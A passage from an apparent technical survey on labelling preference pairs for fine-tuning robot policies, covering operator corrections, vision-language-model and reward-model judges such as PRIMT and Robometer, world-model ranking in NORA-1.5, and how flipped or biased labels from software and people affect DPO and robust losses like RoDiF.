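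The operator has to be able to do the task through the robot, which is harder than recognising a good attempt on video. Plugging in the USB lamp, for example, requires sub-millimetre accuracy while the other arm holds the power strip. Wu and colleagues report the number of corrections but not how many hours they took. When asked to rate the system, about 80% or more of their operators found it physically effortless and quick to learn, but only about 56% agreed that resetting between trials was quick.

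Operators also wait much of the time for something to correct. If a policy needs help in one attempt out of ten, collecting 30 corrections means watching about 300 attempts. At 25 seconds each, that takes about two hours, not counting resets and demonstrations. As the policy improves, each correction takes longer to find. In APO's repeated rounds, the operator supplied a smaller share of the actions as the policy got better, but someone still had to watch the attempts.

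Yan and colleagues designed RedFlow to produce corrections without an operator. It collects a fixed set of successful and failed attempts and groups moments with similar joint positions and estimated progress. The correction for a poor action chunk is a weighted average of the better chunks in its group. The average success rate rose from 56.2% to 68.2% on LIBERO and from 56.7% to 74.7% on three real-world tasks.

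These corrections are also synthetic, and the averages can be misleading when a group contains two different ways of doing the task. RedFlow also leaves a poor chunk uncorrected if its group contains no better one. If the plug caught on the rim in every recorded attempt, the software may have nothing to copy, but an operator could still insert the plug.

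## Pairs labelled by vision-language models, reward models and world models

Ranking and correcting attempts takes a person's time for as long as the robot keeps making them, but a learned model can label pairs without anyone watching. A general vision-language model can compare images of two attempts and choose the one that better fits the instruction. A reward model makes the same choice after training on robot recordings. A world model predicts what the scene will look like after a movement, so it can help rank movements that the robot never carries out. None of these models needs the keypoints and written rules in GRAPE's cost code, but a developer can't read the models, as they could read that code, to find out why one attempt ranked higher.

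### Asking a general model which attempt is better

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model to compare two attempts by their last images alone. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reproduce its prompt in *ROBOMETER*, a paper on a reward model for robots. Under this prompt, the vision-language model must describe both images, then answer 0 if the first is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if it finds no difference.

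Using one image per attempt takes little compute but, like a success label, leaves out how the robot reached the outcome. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the bowl, the image may not show the outcome either.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge more information, using GPT-4o twice on each pair. One copy receives selected video frames: the first, the last, and those where the arm almost stops, changes its motion abruptly or starts a new phase. The other receives only the recorded positions and actions, as text.

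Their examples from a simulated door-opening task show how the two copies fail. In one pair, both attempts failed and ended in similar-looking positions. The copy with images found no difference, while the copy with text picked out the attempt that had moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, the gripper touched the hinge side of the door in one attempt and the handle in the other. The frames showed the mistake, but the copy with text rated the attempts as equal. It also rated two attempts as equally successful when only one had opened the door.

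Wang and colleagues tested when the labels agree with human judgement by having experts label 200 pairs from a button-pressing task. They sorted the pairs into 20 groups by how different the frames looked, and then again by how much the attempts differed in the abruptness of their motion. Labels from images were generally more accurate when the frames looked more different, and labels from text were generally more accurate when the motion differed more. With about ten pairs per group, the accuracy for any one group is very uncertain, but the trend matches the door examples. The trend is inconvenient for fine-tuning because a well-trained policy's attempts tend to look alike.

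Each copy of GPT-4o answers several times, with the order of the attempts shuffled, and the majority answer becomes its label. Its confidence is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{c} + s\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the majority and $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence the model stated in those answers. If four of five answers favour attempt A with an average stated confidence of 0.9, then $C$ is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. When the copies agree and at least one is confident, the software accepts the label. When they disagree, it gives more weight to the images if the attempts look different and to the text if the motions differ. When neither copy is confident, it leaves the pair undecided.

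Giving a single model both the frames and the text worked poorly in tests, so extra information doesn't always improve the labels. Repeated queries also cost money. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94% but lowered task performance by 16% to 26%.

### Sending the uncertain pairs to people

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, use a simpler kind of model and ask people to help label some of the pairs. Their method, PrefVLM, converts the instruction and each image into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It adds up the similarities over each attempt and labels the attempt with the higher total as the better one. (The paper prints this rule with the two cases reversed, probably by mistake.) The scores are rough, and in an expert demonstration of opening a door they followed actual progress only loosely.

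PrefVLM trains a reward model on a vision-language model's labels and uses it to find the doubtful ones. If the reward model gives a label probability $p$, the mismatch between them is $-\log p$, which is 0.11 when $p$ is 90% and 3.0 when it is 5%. PrefVLM keeps labels whose mismatch is below a lower threshold and reverses those above an upper threshold. People label a random sample of the pairs in between, as many as the budget allows. On five simulated manipulation tasks, PrefVLM matched or beat earlier methods with up to half as many human labels.

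This procedure handles random label noise better than systematic label error. Suppose the image model always gives a higher score when the gripper covers the object. The reward model trains on those labels and may learn the same rule. If it does, the mismatch is small and nobody reviews the pair. A developer could guard against this by also having people check some of the labels the software accepted.

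RL-VLM-F, PRIMT and PrefVLM mostly train policies from scratch by fitting a reward model to the labels and then using reinforcement learning, usually in simulation. An untrained policy moves almost at random, so early pairs often contain two attempts that make little progress. PRIMT therefore uses GPT-4o to write programs that produce more sensible attempts to compare. A pretrained robot policy needs this less, so these results don't show how well the same labels would work for fine-tuning one.

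Another part of PRIMT could be useful for pretrained policies. GPT-4o edits a winning attempt to make it worse at one step, for instance by closing the gripper late. If a second check confirms that the edited version is worse, it becomes the rejected half of a new pair. The two attempts differ only around that step, so the pair shows what made one better. Final performance fell considerably when Wang and colleagues left these edited attempts out.

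### Robometer: a reward model trained on robot comparisons

Robometer, which Liang and colleagues released in March 2026, is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. It takes an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. It estimates which video shows the task done better and how far the task has progressed in the first video.

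Nobody compared the videos by hand. The software built the training pairs in three ways:

| Type of pair | Preferred video | Rejected video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | a demonstration, or the attempt with the higher progress score | a failed or less complete attempt at the same task |
| Different tasks | a video that matches the instruction | a video of some other task |
| Rewound video | part of a demonstration played forwards | the same part played forwards and then partly backwards, or entirely backwards |

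The rewound videos imitate a robot undoing its own work, such as taking a grape back out of a bowl. They were the most useful type. Liang and colleagues measured how well Robometer's progress estimates ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The score was 0.64 for the full model and 0.48 without rewound videos. If there were no ties, 82% and 74% of pairs, respectively, would be in the right order.

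Pairs with different outcomes still require someone or something to judge each attempt. In one of Robometer's source datasets, a vision-language model had labelled the successes and failures, and many of the labels were wrong. Liang and colleagues cleaned this dataset with a second vision-language model, removing 45% of the recordings. Any wrong labels that the second model missed stayed in Robometer's training data.

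### Robometer's accuracy

Liang and colleagues tested the direct comparisons on six sets of recordings from three universities, none of which were in the training data. For each set, they report accuracy on 500 pairs of attempts that differed in quality and 500 pairs that showed different tasks. They also ran RL-VLM-F on the same sets with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025.

| Test set | Different quality: RL-VLM-F | Different quality: Robometer | Different tasks: RL-VLM-F | Different tasks: Robometer |
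|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 52.1% | 75.0% | 70.7% | 100.0% |
| USC Koch | 54.4% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| USC Trossen | 66.7% | 76.2% | 64.0% | 99.0% |
| USC xArm | 48.6% | 88.9% | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| MIT Franka | 54.4% | 85.4% | 55.3% | 98.4% |
| UTD SO-101 | 56.7% | 90.0% | 72.7% | 100.0% |
| Average | 55.5% | 82.5% | 65.1% | 97.6% |

Accuracy on pairs that differ in quality matters more for preference data, because both attempts in a preference pair have the same instruction. At 82.5% accuracy, 17.5% of labels would be wrong. Robometer leads RL-VLM-F by 27 points on these pairs and by about 32 on pairs with different tasks.

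Some of these accuracies are less precise than they would be if measured on 500 pairs. Every accuracy would then be a multiple of 0.2%, but 52.1% and 88.9% are not. The USC Franka set contains only 24 recordings of four tasks. If each task has two recordings at each of three quality levels, there are 48 possible pairs of different quality, and 52.1% and 75.0% match 25 and 36 out of 48. The standard error of the 75.0% would then be about 6 points. Still, Robometer scored higher in all twelve comparisons, so its advantage over this version of RL-VLM-F is clear.

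Part of that advantage may come from the test conditions. RL-VLM-F used one image per attempt and Robometer used eight, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of robot training from those of more images. GPT-5-mini could answer that there was no difference, and the paper doesn't explain how those answers were scored. If they counted as errors and made up a fifth of the total, GPT-5-mini would have been right in 69% of the pairs where it chose a winner, not 55.5%. A larger or newer model would probably do better.

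Robometer's comparison has no option for a tie, so it gives each of two successful attempts a probability of being better, although its training pairs rarely included two successes. A developer could discard pairs with a probability near 50%, but a probability far from 50% wouldn't show that the preferred attempt was gentler or safer. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no access to contact forces and was not trained to recognise dangerous states. Somebody who wants a cup held by its handle would still have to supply that preference, as in RAPL.

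Training Robometer took about two days on four H200 GPUs. A developer can download the finished model, so labelling needs only enough hardware to run it. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, select recordings for imitation and detect failures, but they didn't test its labels for fine-tuning a policy on preference pairs.

### NORA-1.5: ranking movements with a world model

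*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a VLA on automatically labelled pairs of short movements instead of whole attempts. The software starts from a moment in a recorded demonstration and has the policy generate several candidate chunks of five actions. It scores the candidates without running any of them on the robot, marks a higher-scoring one as preferred and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and trains the policy with DPO.

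The first signal comes from V-JEPA2-AC, a world model with 1.3 billion parameters. Given the current image and a candidate chunk, it predicts the next image in compressed form, as a list of numbers. The second signal compares the candidate with what the demonstrator did at that moment. The two scores are

$$R_{\text{goal}} = -\lVert E(o_{\text{goal}}) - W(o_t, a)\rVert_1, \qquad R_{\text{demo}} = -\lVert a^{*} - a\rVert_1$$

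Here $a$ is the candidate, $a^*$ is the demonstrated chunk, $W$ is the world model's prediction, and $E(o_{\text{goal}})$ is the goal image in the same compressed form. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Hung and colleagues tried both the last frame of the demonstration (the end goal) and the frame five steps ahead (the subgoal) as the goal image. The combined score is $R_{\text{goal}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{demo}}$.

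Ranking candidate movements by their distance from a demonstration can lead to a good one being rejected. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a cup, and the demonstrator went round it on the left. Candidate A goes slightly left and would clip the bottle, while candidate B passes safely on the right. B could still be rejected because A is closer to the demonstration.

| Candidate | Distance from demonstrated chunk | Predicted distance from goal | Combined score |
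|---|---|---|---|
| A, clips the bottle | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| B, passes on the right | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.70 |

The demonstration signal scores A higher because A's numbers are closer to the demonstrator's. The world model scores B higher, but only by 0.10. The demonstration signal's margin for A is 0.20 after halving, so A has the higher combined score. B would need a predicted advantage of more than 0.20 to overtake it. This label error is systematic, because every safe route on the right would score lower than a poor copy of the route on the left.

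Using a subgoal doesn't fully solve this. The subgoal image, taken from the demonstration five steps later, shows the arm on the left of the bottle, so a prediction with the arm on the right would also look wrong. The end goal depends less on the route, but five actions may barely bring the scene closer to it. A detour around the bottle may even make the next image look less like the goal than moving straight into the bottle would.

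### What each signal taught the policy

Hung and colleagues compared the signals on SimplerEnv, LIBERO and a Galaxea A1 arm. SimplerEnv has one set of tests that closely matches real images and another that varies features such as lighting and backgrounds. The table gives average success rates.

| Signal used to label pairs | SimplerEnv, matched images | SimplerEnv, varied images | LIBERO | Real arm |
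|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| End goal | 76.4% | 72.5% | 95.0% | not tested |
| Subgoal | 78.7% | 72.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Demonstrated action | 81.2% | 72.5% | 94.9% | 57.7% |
| End goal and demonstrated action | 82.8% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 61.5% |
| Subgoal and demonstrated action | 79.0% | 73.0% | not tested | 70.0% |

The LIBERO results are too close to rank the signals, and so are most of the results with varied images. With matched images, the demonstration signal alone did better than either world-model signal. Much of the difference came from a task that required moving one object next to another while avoiding obstacles. Success on that task fell from 78.7% to 73.9% with the end goal alone but rose to 86.0% with the demonstration signal and 88.0% with both. The demonstrators had avoided the obstacles, so staying close to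 their movements helped.

On the real arm, each policy attempted each of 13 tasks ten times. The demonstration signal alone hardly helped, raising the number of successes from 74 after imitation to 75. Adding the subgoal raised it to 91, a gain of 17 over imitation, or about 2.2 standard errors. On the four tasks that added several distracting objects to the scene, the policy succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts after imitation, 8 with the demonstration signal and 19 with both the signal and the subgoal.

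Hung and colleagues suggest that real tasks allow many good routes, so forcing the policy towards a single one adds noise. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers didn't test a world-model signal alone on the real arm, so the subgoal might have done as well or better without the demonstration signal. The version with the subgoal was also the best of three, so its gain is probably overstated.

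The method saves robot time because labelling more candidates takes only more computing. But it still needs demonstrations to supply the starting image, the goal image and the comparison action. Hung and colleagues had collected 1,000 demonstrations on the Galaxea arm. If the policy drops a grape and no demonstrator ever did, the demonstrations contain no starting image for ranking ways to pick it up again. Hung and colleagues don't report how much computing the labelling took. They report about 960 hours on H100 processors for an earlier stage, training the network that produces NORA-1.5's actions.

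### How the judges' errors differ

All of these judges have trouble telling apart attempts that look nearly alike, and a near miss often looks like a success. Liang and colleagues saw this when they used RoboReward, another reward model for robots, to train a robot with reinforcement learning to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successful, but 45 of them had failed, often because the robot had handled the wrong object. In a separate training run, Robometer marked 18 attempts as successful, and all 18 were.

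General models can have the same bias towards success. Liang and colleagues tested whether automatic judges could detect failures in 100 recordings of a Franka arm. Averaged over seven tasks, GPT-5-mini recognised every success but only 20% of failures. Robometer recognised 70% of successes and 77% of failures, though on towel folding it was barely better than chance.

Brief events can fall between the frames. If an attempt lasts 20 seconds and the judge receives eight evenly spaced frames, the gaps are almost three seconds. A half-second contact would appear in a frame only about one time in six. If it knocks over a glass, later frames may show the glass on its side, but they wouldn't show a hard bump that left everything standing. PRIMT's selection of frames is more likely to include a sudden jolt, and its text record could include a jolt that happens between frames. Reducing every video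 to eight frames also hides its length, which stops Robometer from using duration as a shortcut but also keeps it from telling a fast success from a slow one.

An unfamiliar robot doesn't always make a reward model less accurate. Robometer was trained without recordings from the Trossen or SO-101 arms, and its accuracy on pairs of different quality was 76.2% on one and 90.0% on the other. On the Franka, which was in the training data, its accuracy was 75.0% in one laboratory and 85.4% in another. The tasks and camera positions may therefore matter as much as the robot. A world model depends on the robot more directly because it has to predict what each command will do. Hung and colleagues attribute some of the noise in their goal signal to the limited data used to train V-JEPA2-AC.

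A developer can adapt a reward model to new recordings if those recordings are labelled. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and successes, eight hours of further training on one GPU raised Kendall's tau for Robometer from 0.44 to 0.79. If there were no ties, this would mean that the share of pairs in the right order rose from 72% to 89%. But RoboFAC has more than 10,000 labelled recordings, and a developer with a new robot may have only a few dozen.

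The bias towards demonstrations is most obvious in NORA-1.5, where it is part of the score, but a reward model can also learn it from its training pairs. Demonstrations are usually the preferred examples in Robometer's data, and Liang and colleagues made some of the failures by adding random noise to demonstrated actions. A model trained on such pairs could partly learn to recognise smooth, human-guided movement instead of a completed task, and might then rank a smooth near miss above a clumsy success. Testing the model on a few recordings of clumsy successes and smooth failures would reveal this.

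## What wrong labels do to the fine-tuned policy

Suppose people who compare a gentle grasp with a rough one prefer the gentle one 95% of the time, but a software bug then reverses 30% of the labels at random. A recorded label favours the gentle grasp if the person chose it and the bug left the label alone, or if the person chose the rough grasp and the bug reversed the label. For a true preference probability $p$ and a flip rate $e$, the recorded probability is therefore

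$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Here that gives 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The bug reduces it from 2.94 to 0.75, but the gentle grasp still has the higher score. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, the recorded preference stays on the same side of 50% as the true one. Strong preferences shrink the most, as the following values for a 30% flip rate show.

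| True preference | True log-odds | Recorded preference | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 70% | 0.85 |

Random flips therefore preserve the order of the behaviours but blur the difference between a slight flaw and a disaster.

More data helps because the flips average out. For slight preferences, reaching the same certainty takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A developer who knows the flip rate can also solve the formula for $p$ to recover the original strength of the preference.

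More data doesn't correct systematic errors. Suppose labellers compare videos of a robot arm going around a glass with videos of it taking the short way and hitting the glass. If the camera angle hides the contact, they may choose the short way every time. People who could see the contact might choose the detour 95% of the time, but the recorded preference for it would be zero, however many pairs the developer collected. Faulty cost code and automatic judges can produce the same kind of error.

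### Fifteen pairs

GRAPE's hardware experiments appear to have used 15 preference pairs, one for each task. With so few pairs, even randomly flipped labels may not average out. The damage depends on how many different lessons the policy has to learn from the pairs. The table shows the chance that wrong labels outnumber correct ones for at least one lesson.

| What the 15 pairs cover | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
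|---|---|---|
| One lesson, 15 pairs | under 0.01% | 5% |
| Three lessons, 5 pairs each | 3% | 41% |
| Fifteen lessons, 1 pair each | 79% | over 99% |

If the tasks have something in common, such as the need to release objects gently, the other 14 pairs may outweigh a wrong one. But a policy with billions of parameters can fit all 15 labels separately, including any that are wrong.

The DPO loss makes this worse, because it gives the most weight to labels the policy contradicts. Suppose training has already given the policy a margin of 2 in favour of gentle grasps. A similar pair now has an update factor of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, if its label is correct, and $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, if its label is reversed. The wrong label has about seven times the weight of a correct one, and this ratio grows as the policy learns the right behaviour.

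With too few pairs, preference training can do worse than imitation even when every label is correct. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested preference methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with a program supplying the labels. Two versions of contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly on pairs much as DPO does, averaged 67% to 68% success with 500 pairs, compared with 57% for imitation. With 50 pairs, they averaged 42% to 43%, below imitation's 46%. These policies were small networks without the broad pretraining of a VLA, so a generalist policy could need a quite different number of pairs before preference training starts to help.

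### Discounting labels that conflict with the rest

In RoDiF, Vatsa and colleagues treat each label as a constraint on the policy. Relative to the reference policy, the fine-tuned policy should favour the preferred behaviour over the rejected one. If all the labels are correct, the policy that the user wants satisfies every constraint. A single wrong label rules that policy out. RoDiF therefore looks for a policy that satisfies most of the constraints but may violate a share $\gamma$ of them.

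For $N$ comparisons with margins $m_i$, and with the temperature setting of 1 that the experiments used, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(m_i) \;-\; \nu(1-\gamma)N\right)$$

where $\nu$ is a scaling factor close to 1. Each comparison contributes a vote, $\sigma(m_i)$, which is near 1 when the policy agrees with the label and near 0 when it disagrees. The loss falls as the votes add up, and the pressure to win more of them eases once the total passes the threshold.

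Differentiating the two losses shows how a label loses influence. RoDiF also multiplies every update by a factor that is the same for all comparisons. The table omits this factor.

| Policy's margin for the labelled winner | Weight in DPO | Weight in RoDiF |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (strongly disagrees with the label) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +4 (strongly agrees with the label) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

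If the policy has learned from most labels to prefer gentle grasps, a stray label favouring a rough one has little effect under RoDiF but gets almost the maximum weight under DPO.

RoDiF cannot independently check which labels are wrong, so it follows the majority. When Vatsa and colleagues flipped more than half the labels in one task, the policy learned the opposite preference. The method also offers little protection against the hidden collision with the glass, because the wrong labels in that class all agree. It could even discard correct labels. If most pairs favour short paths and a few rightly favour a detour around a glass, a large $\gamma$ allows RoDiF to ignore those few.

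### RoDiF with up to 30% of labels flipped

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that showed the preferred behaviour, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with different shares of flipped labels.

| Task and preferred behaviour | Before | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, passing on the left | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
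| Push blocks to targets, red to red | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sort blocks into boxes, red before blue | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Align a hollow box, pushing from inside | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stack blocks in a chosen colour order | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the policies kept most of their improvement, although all five did slightly worse than with clean labels. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance, since each evaluation of the aligning and stacking tasks used only 20 attempts, and the pushing policy did better with 20% of its labels flipped than with none. Success rates mostly stayed within a few points of where they started, which was only 5% for the aligning task.

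A version of DPO for diffusion policies performed about as well as RoDiF with clean labels but got worse as the share of flipped labels rose. Vatsa and colleagues also compared three other preference losses, apparently only on the obstacle task.

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| IPO | 63% | 47% | 58% |
| SimPO | 43% | 9% | 21% |

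CPO, which includes an imitation term, was as insensitive to flipped labels as RoDiF but learned the preference less well to begin with. IPO and SimPO did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%. More wrong labels shouldn't help, so their results probably vary a lot between training runs.

The researchers produced these pairs without human labellers. They chose a preferred behaviour for each task, sorted rollouts by whether they showed it, and reversed the labels of randomly selected pairs. They paired every winner with every loser, so 20 winning and 20 losing rollouts of the obstacle task made 400 pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, each winner still wins about 14 of its 20 pairs and has less than a 2% chance of losing most of them. Flipping pairs independently is a mild test of labelling mistakes, because a person who mistook a winning rollout for a losing one would put it on the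 wrong side of every comparison.

The choice of $\gamma$ also helped on two tasks, avoiding obstacles and pushing blocks. Vatsa and colleagues set it to 0 for clean labels, 0.3 when 20% of labels were flipped and 0.4 when 30% were, but a developer wouldn't normally know the flip rate. On the other three tasks they used 0.45 throughout, which is a more realistic test.

### A correct rollout label can give wrong step labels

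RoDiF assumes that a rollout's label also holds at every step. The invented example below shows what happens when a clumsy success is labeled as preferred over a mostly careful failure.

| Step | Preferred rollout | Rejected rollout | Which action was better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brushes a glass on the way to the grape | keeps clear of the glass | rejected |
| 2 | closes beside the grape | grips the grape | rejected |
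| 3 | opens and moves back to the grape | lifts the grape | no fair comparison |
| 4 | grips the grape | carries it towards the bowl | no fair comparison |
| 5 | carries it over the bowl | lets go outside the bowl | preferred |
| 6 | releases it into the bowl | moves away empty | preferred |

The rollout label is correct, because only the preferred rollout ends with the grape in the bowl. But it produces two wrong step labels, and two more that compare actions from different situations. Moving back to the grape after missing it and lifting it after gripping it were both sensible.

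Wrong step labels add to the effect of flipped rollout labels. Suppose a correct rollout label is wrong for 25% of steps. If 30% of rollout labels are also flipped at random, 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 40%, of step labels are wrong. These errors can also be systematic. If the policy's best placements usually follow an approach that brushes the glass, collecting more pairs will strengthen the preference for brushing it.

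The obstacle task hardly tests the assumption, because an arm that passes on the left is on the preferred side for much of its path.

Taranovic and colleagues measured a related problem in a network trained to score 64-step segments from pairwise labels. A label constrains only a segment's total score, so the network can divide that total among the steps in many ways. With 500 pairs, policies that used each segment's total succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, while those that used single-step scores succeeded in 63% to 67%.

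The segments came from four policies of different skill, so good and bad actions were rarely mixed within one segment. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when good and bad actions are mixed, because it gives every action in a segment the same weight. In the grape example, the method would reinforce the brush against the glass along with the successful release.

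### How often people contradict themselves and each other

When people in the *FARPLS* study judged a pair of robot videos a second time, they repeated their answer 79% of the time with the plain interface and 89% with the improved one. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{same answer}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

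The error rates would then be about 12% and 6%. These figures are rough because people could also call a pair a tie, and errors are more common in close comparisons.

Different people agree with each other about as well. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged the same 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. They were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. If each pair had one correct answer and the annotators made errors independently, each would have been wrong on about 7% to 8% of pairs, and their majority vote on less than 2%. But 67 of the 200 pairs compared a success with a failure, which is usually easy to judge. If the annotators agreed on all of those, they were unanimous on only about 70% of the rest.

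Training annotators can reduce disagreement between them. *RoboJudge* (2026) reports four practice rounds in which annotators scored generated robot videos from 1 to 5 and reviewers gave feedback. Exact agreement rose from 33% to 53%, and agreement within one point from 76% to 92%. These were scores rather than pairwise choices, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, if the scoring guide leaves out contact force, training may teach everyone to ignore it.

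Fatigue is harder to quantify. Before building its interface, *FARPLS* interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs. Several were bored or mentally exhausted, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". In the main study, where each person compared 105 different pairs, people took less time per pair as they went on. *FARPLS* attributes this to practice, but people may also have become less careful. Confidence ratings wouldn't have identified the weaker labels, because they didn't differ significantly between the two interfaces, even though people using the plain one were clearly less consistent.

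A faster interface can compensate for some labelling errors if they are random. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), experts sorted videos of simulated robots into groups and compared whole groups. They gave 86.7% more preferences than with separate pairs. Putting one video in the wrong group affects every comparison that includes it, so the labels aren't fully independent. If they were, the extra preferences would roughly offset a random flip rate of 13%.

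### When labellers err in the same direction

How people watch a robot can shift their preferences in a consistent direction. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people simulations of a wheeled robot trying to drive past a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the person's viewpoint. Participants gave the same answer in any two of these interfaces only 67% to 69% of the time.

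Nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. But when participants chose differently, they tended to favour shorter, straighter paths in the videos, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person.

de Heuvel and colleagues then trained a policy on the labels from each interface. The policy from virtual reality stayed at least 1.33 metres from the person on average, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy from the overhead video. The policy from the person's viewpoint took longer routes, averaging 5.4 metres instead of the 4.9 metres of the other two. Each result averages 1,000 simulated drives but appears to come from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

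*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences. One person interviewed for *FARPLS* assumed the robot couldn't pick up a can it had knocked over. When a video showed it doing so, he changed how much weight he gave to collisions. If every labeller starts with the same wrong assumption, their early labels will share the same error. Showing labellers what the robot can do before they start might prevent this.

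### Human and synthetic labels on the same tasks

Researchers often replace human labellers with programs when they test preference methods. B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, included simulated labellers that made random mistakes, skipped pairs or gave more weight to the end of a clip. Many later experiments used only a perfect labeller, which always picks the behaviour that scores higher under a known formula.

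*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared this perfect labeller with a crowd of 2,033 people. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and their most common answer became its label. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

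In the first round, the crowd and the formula labelled the same clips. The table shows how often their labels agreed and how well the policies performed. A score of 1 means a policy did as well as one trained directly on the formula at the same stage.

| Task | Crowd agreed with formula, first round | After first round: crowd labels | After first round: formula labels | After all ten rounds: crowd labels | After all ten rounds: formula labels |
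|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd's early labels worked slightly better than the formula's, even though the two often differed (on 42% of pairs for running). If these differences had been random flips, the crowd would have needed about 39 times as many pairs to teach a slight preference equally well. But the untrained robot was moving almost at random, so many pairs probably had no clear winner. People could call such a pair a tie, whereas the formula always picked a winner. A difference on a close pair does far less harm than a reversed label on a pair with an obvious winner.

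Later in training, the formula's labels worked better than people's. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people had trouble guiding the robot once its movements were close to the target behaviour. This matters for fine-tuning because a pretrained policy's attempts may also differ only slightly. However, the comparison favours the formula because the same formula also measured performance. If people had a different idea of good walking, their labels would count as mistakes. The policy trained on people's walking labels ran instead of walking, with both feet leaving the ground.

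People in the crowd agreed with each other more as training went on, even though their labels became less useful than the formula's. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues also tried keeping only the 100 first-round pairs on which people agreed most. Using these instead of 100 random pairs lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, and made little difference for running. Discarding disputed pairs may remove the close comparisons a policy still needs to learn from.

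Taranovic and colleagues collected human labels for two of their simulated tasks, with ten people each comparing 50 pairs per task. One version of their method beat imitation by about 12 percentage points on both tasks. With 50 synthetic labels, the same version beat imitation by 13 points on pressing a button and 17 on opening a door. The gains are similar but not directly comparable, because the experiments must have differed in more than their labels. Imitation alone succeeded in 69% of attempts at the button task in the synthetic experiment and only 45% in the human one.

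The hardware test of RAPL is closer to fine-tuning a pretrained robot policy. In that test, synthetic rankings worked about as well on average as half as many human rankings.
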